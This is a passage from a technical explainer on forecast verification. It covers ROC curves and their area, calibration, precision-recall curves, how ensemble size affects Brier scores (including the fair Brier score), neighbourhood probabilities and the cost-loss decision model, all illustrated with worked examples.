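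Some researchers rescale the area to a skill score, 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0 for no discrimination and 1 for perfect discrimination. The ensemble's skill score is 0.71. There is no agreed standard for a good area. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, propose calling areas from 0.75 to 0.85 "substantial" and those from 0.85 to 0.95 "strong". Such labels are risky for pooled data, because the two imaginary stations with different climates had a pooled area of 0.79 even though the forecasts had no skill at either station.

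The statistician David Hand has a more basic objection, which Dimitriadis and colleagues restate for calibrated forecasts. The AUC amounts to an average over decision thresholds, but the weight of each threshold depends on the forecasts, so two systems are judged by different standards. Hand calls this dependence "absurd". Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest using the discrimination term of the Brier score instead. This term is 0.0235 for the ensemble. Like the AUC, it ignores calibration, but it weights the thresholds the same way for every system.

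### The binormal model

The straight-line area depends on how many points there are. Mason preferred to fit a smooth curve by assuming that the weight of evidence has a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution before events and another before non-events. Let the means be μ₁ before events and μ₀ before non-events, and the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. If Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and z its inverse, the curve satisfies

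z(H) = a + b z(F), with a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and b = σ₀/σ₁

On axes scaled by z, the ROC curve is therefore a straight line. The area follows from its meaning as a chance. The difference between a random event's X and a random non-event's X is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₁² + σ₀². The chance that it is positive is

AUC = Φ(a/√(1 + b²))

Mason tested the model on 364 forecasts of afternoon rain in Canberra from 1987 to 1995. On the transformed axes, the points lay close to a straight line, with a correlation of 0.997. The area under the ROC curve is 0.82, whether calculated from the fitted line or by joining the original points with straight lines. The evidence need not be normally distributed, as long as some increasing transformation would make both distributions normal.

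The two areas agree for Canberra because the forecasters used many different probabilities. The four-member ensemble has only four points between the ends. A least-squares line through them on the transformed axes has a = 1.97 and b = 1.24, which gives an area of 0.89 instead of 0.854. Most of the difference comes from the stretch between F = 0.238 and F = 1, where the ensemble has no points and the smooth curve lies above the straight segment joining those two points.

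The assumptions matter even more with a single table. Finley's tornado forecasts give one point, and the straight-line area is (1 + H − F)/2 = 0.76. One point cannot determine both a and b, but if the standard deviations are equal (b = 1), the binormal area is 0.93. A straight-line area from one study is therefore not comparable with a binormal area from another.

### Why the curve ignores calibration

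Suppose a forecaster relabels every probability p as g(p), where g is strictly increasing. Then p ≥ t exactly when g(p) ≥ g(t), so a warning threshold of g(t) for the new probabilities selects the same cases as a threshold of t for the old ones. Every contingency table stays the same, and so do the ROC curve and its area.

Relabelling the ensemble's five probabilities with their observed frequencies, 0.02 to 0.70, improved the Brier score from 0.0745 to 0.0665 but left the AUC at 0.854. Relabelling them 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 would also leave the AUC at 0.854, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.74 because an event that occurs 10% of the time would never have a forecast below 90%.

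Poorly calibrated forecasts can have the same area under the ROC curve as well-calibrated ones. Glahn regards this as a major deficiency because a verifier has to judge the forecasts that people received. He also doubts that users can correct the probabilities themselves. Their correction would work only if the system's errors stayed the same, and if the forecaster noticed the bias and removed it, the users' correction would make the probabilities worse.

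Mason considers the same property an advantage, because it separates skill at forecasting the weather from skill at expressing the forecast as a probability. In Canberra it rained after 16 of the 33 forecasts of 30%, so those forecasts were probably too low, but they still helped to separate wet afternoons from dry ones. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting, Vogel and Walz, 2019) describes the curve as a measure of potential predictive ability, the ability forecasts would have after post-processing, and recommends showing a reliability diagram beside it.

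Canadian lightning forecasts from July 2003 support both views. Wilson and Burrows, in *Spatial Verification Using the Relative Operating Characteristic Curve*, found ROC areas slightly above 0.75, their rough lower limit for useful discrimination. Yet the forecasts for individual grid points had a reliability term of 0.077 and a resolution of only 0.016, so a constant forecast of the base rate would have had a better Brier score. When Wilson and Burrows counted any lightning within 100 km, resolution rose to 0.106, but the reliability term rose to 0.117, so the base rate would still have scored better. They concluded that these wider-area forecasts might become useful after calibration.

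The AUC can also fail to show the benefit of calibration. Gneiting and colleagues compared one-day forecasts of rain in the West Sahel during the 2014 monsoon. The raw ECMWF ensemble had an AUC of 0.77, and two post-processed versions had 0.75 and 0.76. A researcher who looked only at these values would see no reason to post-process the ensemble. The AUC is a sensible guide for a developer who plans to recalibrate a stable system, but a member of the public reading today's probability also needs that probability to be calibrated.

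### Why the curve should be concave

A concave ROC curve gets steadily less steep from left to right, as the ensemble's does. Its slopes fall from 21 to 0.18. Each slope is the share of events in one row divided by the share of non-events in that row. In terms of the row's observed frequency o and the base rate s, this equals

slope = [o/(1 − o)] × [(1 − s)/s]

For the top row, o = 0.70 and s = 0.10, so the slope is 2.33 × 9 = 21. Because the slope rises with o, the curve is concave exactly when the event never becomes less frequent as the forecast probability rises. Gneiting and Vogel (2022) prove this for both discrete and continuous forecasts.

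Issuing a warning whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold makes sense only if higher forecasts mean a higher chance of the event. Where the ROC curve is not concave, this rule leads to warnings for some forecasts but not for others that were followed by the event more often. Medical researchers have called it "unethical" to base treatment decisions on such a curve.

In practice, nearly every ROC curve has irregularities due to chance. In Mason's Canberra record, rain followed six of the seven forecasts of 70% but only two of the three forecasts of 80%. The curve therefore gets steeper where it should get flatter, but three forecasts are too few to conclude that 80% meant a lower chance of rain than 70%.

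The PAV algorithm, which pools neighbouring forecasts when their observed frequencies are in the wrong order, also makes the ROC curve concave. In Canberra it would merge the forecasts of 70% and 80% into one group with eight rainy afternoons out of ten. The new curve is the concave hull of the old one, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend using only these corrected curves to compare forecasts.

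The correction never lowers the area under the curve, because the hull lies on or above the original curve. Gneiting and colleagues call the gain a "free lunch". In the West Sahel, the correction raised the area for a climatology-based forecast from 0.71 to 0.72. But part of any gain is due to chance, as with the CORP diagram.

A binormal curve is concave everywhere only if the two standard deviations are equal. The curve fitted to the ensemble, with b = 1.24, is convex only at false alarm rates below about two in a million. When the standard deviations differ more, the convex part can include thresholds that people use.

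### Precision-recall curves

The ROC curve doesn't show how many warnings are false, and for rare events such as Finley's tornadoes most can be false even when F is small. A precision-recall curve does show this. It is the performance diagram with its axes swapped, so recall is the hit rate and precision is the success ratio, the share of warnings followed by the event. Pic and colleagues give the formula that connects the two curves:

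precision = sH/[sH + (1 − s)F]

At a fixed base rate s, each ROC point with H above 0 corresponds to exactly one precision-recall point, and vice versa. The table applies the formula to the ensemble and to a hypothetical ensemble with the same hit and false alarm rates for an event ten times rarer.

| Warn if | Hit rate (recall) | False alarm rate | Precision, s = 0.10 | Precision, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
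| k = 4 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| k ≥ 3 | 0.34 | 0.029 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| k ≥ 2 | 0.62 | 0.087 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| k ≥ 1 | 0.86 | 0.238 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Both events have the same ROC curve, with an area of 0.854. But for the rarer event, more than 80% of warnings would be false even if the service issued them only when all four members agreed.

Precision also magnifies differences that are hard to see on a ROC diagram. Suppose the base rate is 0.01 and two systems each detect half of the events, one with a false alarm rate of 0.02 and the other with a rate of 0.01. Their ROC points are very close together, but their precisions are 0.20 and 0.34.

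Even so, Pic and colleagues, following 2006 work by Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich, show that one forecast dominates another on one diagram exactly when it does on the other, provided both curves come from recalibrated forecasts. A forecast dominates if its curve is at least as high as the other forecast's everywhere and higher somewhere. If the curves cross, the better forecast depends on the user.

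Joining precision-recall points with straight lines is a mistake because it can overstate precision. In the running example, a service that tossed a coin to choose between the rules "k ≥ 1" and "always warn" would expect 93 hits and 557 false alarms, a precision of 0.14. The midpoint of the straight line between the two rules gives 0.19.

### Pooling curves over locations

A global model has a separate ROC curve at every grid point, and researchers usually want to combine them. They commonly do this by adding up the contingency tables from all locations, which requires deciding how to match decision thresholds across locations. Pic and colleagues show that if the thresholds are matched poorly, the combined curve may not preserve a ranking that holds at every location.

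An example with yes/no forecasts shows how this can happen to precision. At a place with 10 events, forecaster A has 9 hits and 1 false alarm, and forecaster B has 8 hits and 1 false alarm. At a more difficult place with 100 events, A has 50 hits and 150 false alarms, and B has 2 hits and 8 false alarms. A has the higher hit rate and the higher precision at both places. When the counts from both places are added together, however, A's precision is 59/210 = 0.28 and B's is 10/19 = 0.53. B's is higher because B rarely warns at the difficult place, where both forecasters have low precision.

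Pic and colleagues examine two published rules for matching thresholds for ROC curves. The developers of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model, multiplied each forecast's distance from the local median by the same factor everywhere. The other rule shifts the forecasts at each location by the same multiple of their local standard deviation.

Pic and colleagues tested both rules on two-day temperature forecasts from 2020 at two grid points, one near Shetland and one in eastern Greenland. The event was a temperature above the local 75th percentile. At both points ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast dominated GraphCast, which dominated Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Pooling with either rule made the ECMWF and GraphCast curves cross, which would wrongly suggest that some users at these points should prefer GraphCast.

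Their theoretical example shows a likely cause. Two forecasters, A and B, predict a normally distributed quantity at two locations, and the event is an observation above the 95th percentile. A's forecasts have a correlation of 0.85 with the observations and B's have 0.80, so A's ROC curve dominates B's at both locations. One forecaster's values at the second location are then doubled. This is a strictly increasing transformation, so it doesn't change that location's ROC curve, but it does change which points the pooling rule combines.

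The paper assigns the doubled values to B, which would only push B's pooled curve further below A's, since the average of two points on a concave curve never lies above the curve. The ranking can reverse if the doubled values are A's. If A warns whenever the forecast exceeds the event threshold, a setting that both rules include, it has F = 0.02 and H = 0.56 at the first location. At the second, where the doubled forecasts exceed the threshold far more often, it has F = 0.17 and H = 0.94. The base rates are equal, so the pooled point is the average, F = 0.095 and H = 0.75. At that false alarm rate, B has a hit rate of 0.78, although A would have reached 0.85 at either location alone.

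The remedy is to recalibrate the forecasts at each location with the PAV algorithm, which makes every local curve concave, and then combine corresponding points on the local curves, interpolating between the counts where necessary. Pic and colleagues offer two ways to match the points. One uses frequency bias, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 at each location. The other matches them where the curves meet a set of parallel lines that slope down at 45 degrees. Both methods keep the pooled curve concave and preserve any ranking that holds at every location. For the two grid points, both restore the correct order of the three models.

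Neither method can produce one ranking for all locations when the models rank differently from place to place. For summer temperatures above the 98th percentile, no model dominated at every land grid point, so the order of the pooled curves holds on average but may not hold at a particular place. Adding up counts also gives every event equal weight, wherever it occurs. Recalibration makes the curve look better than it should, and this effect is largest at grid points with few events.

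### Official uses

The World Meteorological Organization requires ROC curves in the verification of long-range temperature forecasts, as Gneiting and colleagues noted in 2019. The Met Office's *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)*, a guide to its seasonal forecasts, links its curves to WMO's standard verification system. The Met Office maps the area under the curve at each grid point, with yellow for 0.7 or more, orange for 0.8 and red for 0.9. Values below 0.6 are grey or light blue and mean that the forecasts there are little better than guesswork.

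The guide suggests using the curve to choose a threshold for action. In its illustration, acting whenever the probability of an unusually warm season exceeds 40% gives a hit rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 15%. "Unusually warm" means the warmest fifth of seasons. At a base rate of 0.20, precision is 0.42, so more than half of the actions would be unnecessary. A user could easily miss this on the ROC diagram. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the action costs and what it saves.

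ECMWF uses the area under the ROC curve as a supplementary headline score for severe weather (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*). The score is calculated for the Extreme Forecast Index for wind speed four days ahead, which compares the ensemble's distribution with the model's own climate. The Brier score would not apply to this index because it is not a probability, but the ROC curve needs only a ranking from low risk to high. The event is a wind speed above each station's 95th percentile over a moving 15-year period, which keeps the base rate similar from place to place. By September 2025 the score had reached its highest value so far in Europe and across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

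For tropical cyclones, ECMWF draws an ordinary ROC curve and a modified one that replaces the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. The forecast is the probability that a cyclone will pass within 120 km of a place during the next ten days. Since the false alarm ratio is 1 minus precision, the modified curve is a precision-recall curve with its axes swapped and the precision axis reversed.

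## What a limited number of members does to the scores

ROC curves, reliability diagrams and Brier scores all depend on the forecast probabilities. For an ensemble, the probability is usually the exceedance fraction k/M, where k is the number of the M members that exceed the threshold. With a few dozen members, this fraction is only an estimate, and its sampling error makes the scores worse even if the model is perfect.

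### Members as random draws

Suppose a centre could run its model infinitely often from slightly different starting conditions. The share q of runs that have the event is the ensemble's underlying probability, which may differ from the real chance of the event. If each of M members independently has the event with probability q, the number k that have it follows a binomial distribution. With q = 0.30 and four members, the chance that no member has the event is 0.7⁴ = 0.24, and the chance that at least two have it is 0.35. The same underlying probability can therefore produce a forecast of 0 one day and 0.50 the next.

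The binomial distribution gives k/M a mean of q and a variance of q(1 − q)/M. If the outcome is y (1 or 0), the expected squared error is

E(k/M − y)² = (q − y)² + q(1 − q)/M

The term (q − y)² is the squared error of an infinitely large ensemble. Averaging over all cases gives

BS_M = BS_∞ + mean of q(1 − q)/M

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, attribute this result to Richardson (2001). The penalty does not depend on the outcomes and halves when the number of members doubles. At q = 0.30 it is 0.0525 with four members and 0.0041 with 51. It is largest at q = 0.50 and zero at 0 and 1, so a small ensemble incurs little penalty if q is usually close to 0 or 1.

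### How much skill a small ensemble loses

If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, the event occurs with probability q, and the expected squared error of q is q(1 − q). The penalty is then BS_∞/M, so the Brier score is 1 + 1/M times what it would be with infinitely many members. With the base rate as the reference forecast, the skill score becomes

BSS_M = 1 − (1 + 1/M)(1 − BSS_∞)

| Members, M | True skill 0.05 | True skill 0.20 | True skill 0.50 |
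|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 10 | −0.045 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 51 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With 10 members, a true skill of 0.05 is measured as −0.045, and a researcher might conclude that the model is worse than the base rate. The measured skill is positive only if the true skill exceeds 1/(M + 1), which is 0.20 for four members and 0.02 for 51. The loss therefore matters most when the true skill is low, as at long lead times.

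Part of the problem is that the ensemble has sampling error and the reference, a constant forecast of the base rate, has none. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that this reference is equivalent to a random ensemble with infinitely many members. In 2005 Müller and colleagues proposed replacing it with a random ensemble of the same size as the one being evaluated. For a calibrated ensemble this restores the true skill exactly, because both Brier scores contain the factor 1 + 1/M, which cancels in their ratio.

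But the random ensemble is easier to beat. In the running example, an ensemble that never predicts the event would score 0.10 against the random ensemble's 0.1125, which gives it a skill of 0.11 even though it contains no information about the weather.

### Why a perfect small ensemble looks overconfident

A reliability diagram groups cases by k/M, the fraction of members that have the event. When all four members have it, q, the probability that each member has the event, may have been close to 1, or it may have been lower and the members agreed by chance. The event will therefore occur after fewer than 100% of these forecasts, even if it always occurs with probability q. For the same reason, it will sometimes occur after a forecast of 0.

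Suppose the event's probability q is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. By Bayes' rule, the event then occurs in (k + 1)/(M + 2) of the cases in which k of the M members predict it. For a perfectly calibrated four-member ensemble, the five observed frequencies are 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83, so the reliability curve has a slope of 0.67 instead of 1. With 51 members the slope is 0.96.

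Ferro and colleagues report that Richardson showed in 2001 that the tilt also appears in more general cases. Forecasts below the base rate are too low and those above it are too high, as also happens when an ensemble's members are too much alike. The tilt increases the reliability term of the Brier score. Small ensembles also lose resolution, because cases with different underlying probabilities get the same k.

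### The fair Brier score

The raw Brier score can also favour the wrong ensemble. If the event has probability o and each member has it with probability q, the expected score is

(q − o)² + o(1 − o) + q(1 − q)/M

Setting q equal to o removes the first term, but moving q towards 0 or 1 reduces the last one. For o below one-half, the best score comes from q = (Mo − ½)/(M − 1), or q = 0 if that expression is negative. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) gives the best q for an event with a probability of 0.25 as 0 with two members, 0.17 with four and 0.21 with eight.

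*Ensemble verification and extreme events* (Ferro, 2017) notes that with 50 members and an event that occurs 1% of the time, an ensemble that never predicts the event gets the best long-run Brier score. Drawing the members from the correct distribution adds 0.0099/50 ≈ 0.0002 to the expected score, while never predicting the event adds 0.01² = 0.0001.

A fair score removes this incentive. Its expected value is best when the members come from the same distribution as the observation. To construct one for the Brier score, it is enough to estimate the penalty q(1 − q)/M from the members themselves. On average,

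E[(k/M)(1 − k/M)] = q(1 − q)(M − 1)/M

so dividing (k/M)(1 − k/M) by M − 1 gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty. Subtracting it produces the fair Brier score:

fair BS = BS − mean of (k/M)(1 − k/M)/(M − 1)

The table shows what a single four-member forecast scores.

| Members with the event, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score if the event occurs | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
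| Fair score if the event occurs | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw score if it does not occur | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Fair score if it does not occur | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 |

Under the fair score, a four-member ensemble with one wrong member scores the same as an ensemble with none. Ferro shows that this is necessary, because if a single wrong member made the score worse, an ensemble could improve its score by never producing an unlikely event. The formula needs at least two members, and no useful fair score exists for a single member.

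In the running example, the correction is 0.0625 for each of the 160 forecasts of 0.25 and the 40 of 0.75, and 0.0833 for each of the 80 forecasts of 0.50. The corrections add up to 19.17, or 0.0192 per forecast, so the Brier score falls from 0.0745 to a fair score of 0.0553. The skill score against the base rate rises from 0.17 to 0.39. The formula for perfectly calibrated ensembles would give 0.0745/1.25 = 0.0596, but this ensemble is not perfectly calibrated because it predicts the event too often.

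The same estimate explains the ensemble's flat reliability curve. The exceedance fractions have a variance of 0.0556, of which 0.0192 comes from sampling and the other 0.0364, or 66%, from real differences in q. A calibrated ensemble with these variances would have a slope of 0.66 in the reliability diagram, and the measured slope was 0.65. Almost all the apparent overconfidence therefore comes from having four members, and increasing the model's spread to correct it would make the forecasts worse. Sampling does not explain the bias, because it does not change the average forecast of 0.13.

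Recalibration lowered the score only to 0.0665. It can't fully make up for missing members because it can't distinguish between cases with the same k.

Ferro's formula can also predict the score for any other number of members. Multiplying the correction by 1 − M/M′ before applying it gives the expected score with M′ members instead of M. With eight members, the ensemble in the running example would score 0.0649, achieving half of the improvement possible from adding members. With 51, it would score 0.0568. A forecasting centre can use these estimates to decide whether a larger ensemble is worth the computing time before buying a computer to run it.

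### Which ensemble should the score describe?

Ferro argued for such corrections in 2007 because a system can get a better raw score just by having more members. Comparisons between physical and machine-learning models now often involve ensembles of different sizes. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of when the monsoon rains would begin in different parts of India. Their work helped to choose the models behind forecasts sent to 38 million farmers in 2025. ECMWF's physical model had 11 members in the archive, while the climatological baseline had 124, one for each year from 1901 to 2024. If both were calibrated, sampling would raise the Brier score by 9% for ECMWF's model and 0.8% for the baseline. Masiwal and colleagues therefore used the fair Brier score.

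Other scores have similar problems. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2015) fits a normal distribution to each ensemble and scores it using the logarithm of the forecast density. In seasonal forecasts of European summer temperature, large ensembles drawn from past climate could get better expected scores than smaller ensembles from a physical model, but correcting for ensemble size reversed the order.

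The correction doesn't always matter much. When Ferro compared seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France, the fair scores were about 5% lower than the raw ones. The two systems typically stayed in the same order, and where the order changed, the difference between them was small compared with its standard error.

The argument for raw scores is that nobody receives an infinitely large ensemble. *Ensemble forecasts*, a page in the documentation for the scoringrules software package, notes that decisions generally have to be based on the available members, not the unknown distribution behind them. The software therefore scores the ensemble as issued unless the user chooses otherwise. For a flood agency that acts on k/M, the sampling error is part of the forecast, and a fair score would overstate the forecast's quality.

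*GenCast* also uses raw scores, but for a different reason. Its ensemble had 50 members, whose starting conditions came from a reanalysis with only nine perturbed members and a control, so a larger ensemble would have to reuse the same few starting conditions. The fair formula treats added members as independent draws, so it would overestimate their benefit. The raw comparison was also reasonably even, because ECMWF's ensemble had 50 members too.

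These positions are compatible. A fair score is better for a developer choosing between two models that could later run with the same number of members, while a raw score is better for a user choosing between two services as they are now. Ferro himself recommends ordinary proper scores when people will use k/M as the forecast probability, although he thinks this is usually the wrong way to interpret an ensemble.

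### When members depend on one another

The fair formula can fail if members share information beyond the forecast situation. Ferro gives a corrected formula for M members whose yes/no forecasts all have the same pairwise correlation c. It multiplies the subtracted term by 1 + cM/(1 − c), which is 1.44 for four members with a correlation of 0.1. But estimating c from the ensemble under evaluation makes the score unfair again, and for some kinds of dependence no useful fair score exists.

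This has become a practical problem because some post-processing methods correct each member using information from all the others. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) tested two neural networks on ECMWF's forecasts of weekly average temperature up to six weeks ahead. One network used information from all the members to correct each one, and the other corrected each member separately. Roberts trained both to minimise the fair CRPS, which applies the fair Brier correction at every event threshold.

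With nine members, the network that linked them had the slightly lower fair score, but its ensemble spread was about 20% larger than its typical error, so its forecasts were underconfident. With three members in training, the spread grew to 2.8 times the error, even though the fair score looked much better still.

Roberts then applied the nine-member versions to 100-member forecasts. For temperatures relative to each forecast system's own normal, the apparent improvement in weeks two to six disappeared, and the linked forecasts seemed worse than the uncorrected ones. Only 24 start dates had 100 members, so the size of this loss is uncertain. The network that treated members separately gave nearly the same results with nine members as with 100.

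Roberts showed with a simple calculation that the problem doesn't depend on neural networks. He took a perfectly reliable three-member ensemble, rescaled the ensemble mean, and stretched each member's distance from it. The adjustments that minimised the fair CRPS lowered it from 0.564 to 0.446, an apparent gain of 21%, although the forecast needed no correction. The same adjustments would give a very large ensemble a spread 2.4 times its error.

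The experiments used the CRPS, but the fair Brier score rests on the same assumption that members are independent. Anyone who uses this score on post-processed ensembles should check reliability separately and repeat the test with more members.

### The ROC area has no standard correction

The AUC also depends on ensemble size, because a small ensemble produces many ties. In the running example, 16% of the event/non-event pairs were ties. More members would separate some of them, usually in the right order.

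In the earlier model, where q is equally likely to take any value and the ensemble is calibrated, the AUC with M members is 5/6 − 1/[3(M + 1)]. This gives 0.77 with four members, 0.80 with 10 and 0.83 with 51 or more. Masiwal and colleagues note that the AUC has no standard adjustment for the number of members. In their comparison over 30 days, ECMWF's physical model had a better Brier skill score than NeuralGCM, Google's partly physical model, but a lower AUC than both NeuralGCM and the climatological baseline. It isn't clear how much of the ECMWF model's low AUC came from having only 11 members.

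The treatment of ties makes the problem worse. The formula that Masiwal and colleagues print gives no credit for a tie, which usually counts as half. With their formula, the area for the running ensemble would be 0.77 instead of 0.85. Until there is an accepted correction, the simplest remedy is to draw random subsets of the larger ensemble so that both systems have the same number of members.

Ensemble size does not explain every disagreement between the AUC and the Brier score. In *Predictability and economic value*, the ROC skill score of an ECMWF ensemble stayed above 40% for ten days, while its Brier skill score fell to zero after day eight. Having only about 50 members would lower the Brier skill score by at most 0.02 if the ensemble predicted the event about as often as it occurred.

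### Smoothed counts

Forecasters can also reduce the sampling error by estimating the probability as (k + 1)/(M + 2), which is the observed frequency derived above for a calibrated ensemble when every value of q is equally likely. This estimate is never 0 or 1, which is sensible because an event may not occur even when all four members predict it. A milder version is (k + ½)/(M + 1).

Both formulas pull every forecast towards 0.50, which is appropriate if the event occurs about half the time. For a less common event, pulling towards the base rate s is better, for example with (k + 2s)/(M + 2). The table shows the results of each formula for the running data.

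| Estimate | Forecasts for k = 0 to 4 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| k/M | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 0.0745 |
| (k + ½)/(M + 1) | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.0788 |
| (k + 1)/(M + 2) | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 | 0.0902 |
| (k + 2s)/(M + 2) | 0.03, 0.20, 0.37, 0.53, 0.70 | 0.0671 |
| Observed frequency | 0.02, 0.15, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.0665 |

The estimate (k + 1)/(M + 2) does slightly worse than always forecasting the base rate, which scores 0.0900. Its poor score comes mostly from the 700 cases with no members above the threshold, where it forecasts 0.17 for an event that occurs 2% of the time. Pulling the forecasts towards the base rate gets almost all the benefit of relabelling and needs only the base rate from the record, which a real service would have to take from earlier years. For very rare events, the main difficulty becomes choosing what to forecast when no member has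 the event.

### Fitted distributions and EMOS

Fitting a distribution to the members takes into account how far each one is from the event threshold, which counting them does not. The four rainfall forecasts of 12, 31, 58 and 95 mm have a mean of 49 mm and a standard deviation of 36 mm. A normal distribution with these values gives a probability of 0.49 for more than 50 mm, close to the 0.50 from counting. For more than 100 mm, it gives 0.08, while counting gives 0.

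The fit also gives a 9% chance of less than 0 mm of rain, so a normal distribution is the wrong shape. When the shape is right, the fitted estimate for an event with a probability of 1% has about half the sampling error of an estimate from counting members. Counting would need nearly four times as many members to match it. With very few members, though, the fitted mean and spread are unreliable. Siegert and colleagues found that normal distributions fitted to five members had an average logarithmic score almost 40% worse than that of the distribution the members came from.

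Forecasters can also "dress" a forecast with past errors. Each member becomes the centre of a distribution whose width reflects earlier errors, and the event probability is the average of the members' probabilities. If each of the four rainfall forecasts had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 mm, the probability of more than 50 mm would be 0.45. Roulston and Smith (2003), in *Combining dynamical and statistical ensembles*, warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. Past errors include the effect of uncertain starting conditions, which the spread of the members already represents.

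Neither a count nor a simple fit corrects a biased model. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Gneiting and colleagues introduced in 2005, does this by learning from past forecasts. In its simplest form for temperature, the forecast is a normal distribution with

mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

The four coefficients are the values that give the best average CRPS on past cases. Suppose the ensemble mean is 28°C, its variance is 1, and the fitted coefficients are a = 1, b = 1, c = 0.25 and d = 2. The corrected distribution has a mean of 29°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C. The probability of more than 30°C is then 25%, compared with 2% for a normal distribution fitted to the raw ensemble.

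EMOS assumes that past errors are a good guide to present ones, which becomes important in forecasts of record heat. EMOS issues a complete distribution, so an ordinary proper score is appropriate. That score evaluates the ensemble and the statistical correction together, so it doesn't show which of them is responsible for a good result.

### Neighbourhood probabilities and the double penalty

A forecast of small-scale events such as thunderstorms can be nearly right and still get a very bad score. CAWCR describes a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong places. This forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, although it could be very valuable to people in the region.

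Suppose a single model run puts a storm in the centre of a block of nine grid squares, but the storm occurs in a corner square. The forecast has a false alarm in one square and a miss in another, so its squared errors add up to 2. A forecast of no storm anywhere has only the miss, so its squared errors add up to 1. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It affects detailed models most, because models too coarse to produce individual storms cannot misplace them.

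A neighbourhood probability treats nearby grid squares as additional possible outcomes. If the model puts a storm in one square of a nine-square block, every square in the block gets a probability of 1/9. If a storm then occurs in exactly one of those squares, the squared errors add up to 0.89, slightly better than the total of 1 for forecasting no storm. For an ensemble, the forecaster averages over both the members and the surrounding squares. This works only if the storm could plausibly have formed in any of the squares, which may not be true near a coast or a mountain range.

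A different approach is to redefine the event as a storm anywhere in the neighbourhood, as Wilson and Burrows did for lightning. This generally raises the probability, and the observations must use the same definition.

Pathak and colleagues compared StormScope with the US physics-based storm model over neighbourhoods of 33 by 33 km. One of their measures, the fractions skill score, compares the share of each neighbourhood with strong radar echoes in the forecast and in the observations. A score of 0.5 is the usual lower limit for a useful forecast. For echoes of at least 40 dBZ, a level typical of moderate to heavy rain, StormScope stayed above this limit for 160 minutes and the US model for 80 minutes.

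A forecast can get a good neighbourhood score even when its rain looks unrealistic. Pathak and colleagues also tested NowcastNet, another machine-learning system, which scored slightly better than StormScope on the neighbourhood critical success index for moderate and heavy rain. In their case studies of severe storms, however, NowcastNet broke the rain into fragments that did not resemble the observed storms.

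### Very large ensembles

Machine-learning models can add members with much less computation. StormScope needs about five and a half minutes on two graphics processors for a two-hour forecast covering the continental United States, and Pathak and colleagues expect this speed to allow large ensembles of storm forecasts. With 1,000 independent members, sampling would lower the skill score of a calibrated ensemble by no more than 0.001, so the choice between raw and fair scores would hardly matter for most events. An event with a probability of 1% would appear in about 10 of the 1,000 members, give or take three, whereas it would appear in no members of a 51-member ensemble 60% of the time.

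More members do not help if they repeat each other's errors. If the yes/no forecasts of any two members have a correlation c that the forecast situation does not explain, then M members have the same sampling error as

M/[1 + (M − 1)c]

independent ones. With c = 0.02, 1,000 members are worth only 48, and no number of members is worth more than 50. Reusing a few starting conditions, as GenCast did, is one possible source of such a correlation. A bias in the model also remains however often one runs it.

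Small ensembles will also remain common in evaluation, because researchers need many years of past forecasts and often have only a few members for each. Roberts had nine members for most start dates, although the method was meant for much larger real-time ensembles. A larger ensemble does not add observed events, so if a river floods five times during the verification period, researchers still have only five floods with which to test the forecasts.

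## From probabilities to decisions

### The cost-loss model

The scores described so far do not measure what a wrong forecast costs the user. A road authority that sends out gritting lorries on a night without ice wastes salt and wages, but if it keeps them in the depot on an icy night, people may be hurt. The cost-loss model, which goes back to a 1922 paper by the meteorologist Anders Ångström, uses such costs to set the decision threshold.

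In this model, a user can protect against an event at a cost C. If they don't and the event occurs, they lose a larger amount, L.

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| User protects | C | C |
| User does not protect | L | 0 |

Suppose a calibrated forecast gives the event a probability q. Protecting costs C whatever happens, while not protecting costs qL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper if qL > C, or

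q > C/L

The best decision threshold p\* is the user's cost-loss ratio. *Predictability and economic value* collects published estimates of this ratio, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should grit whenever the probability of ice exceeds 12.5%. Gritting is still the cheaper policy when the probability is just above that threshold, even though about seven out of eight runs will be unnecessary.

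### Relative economic value

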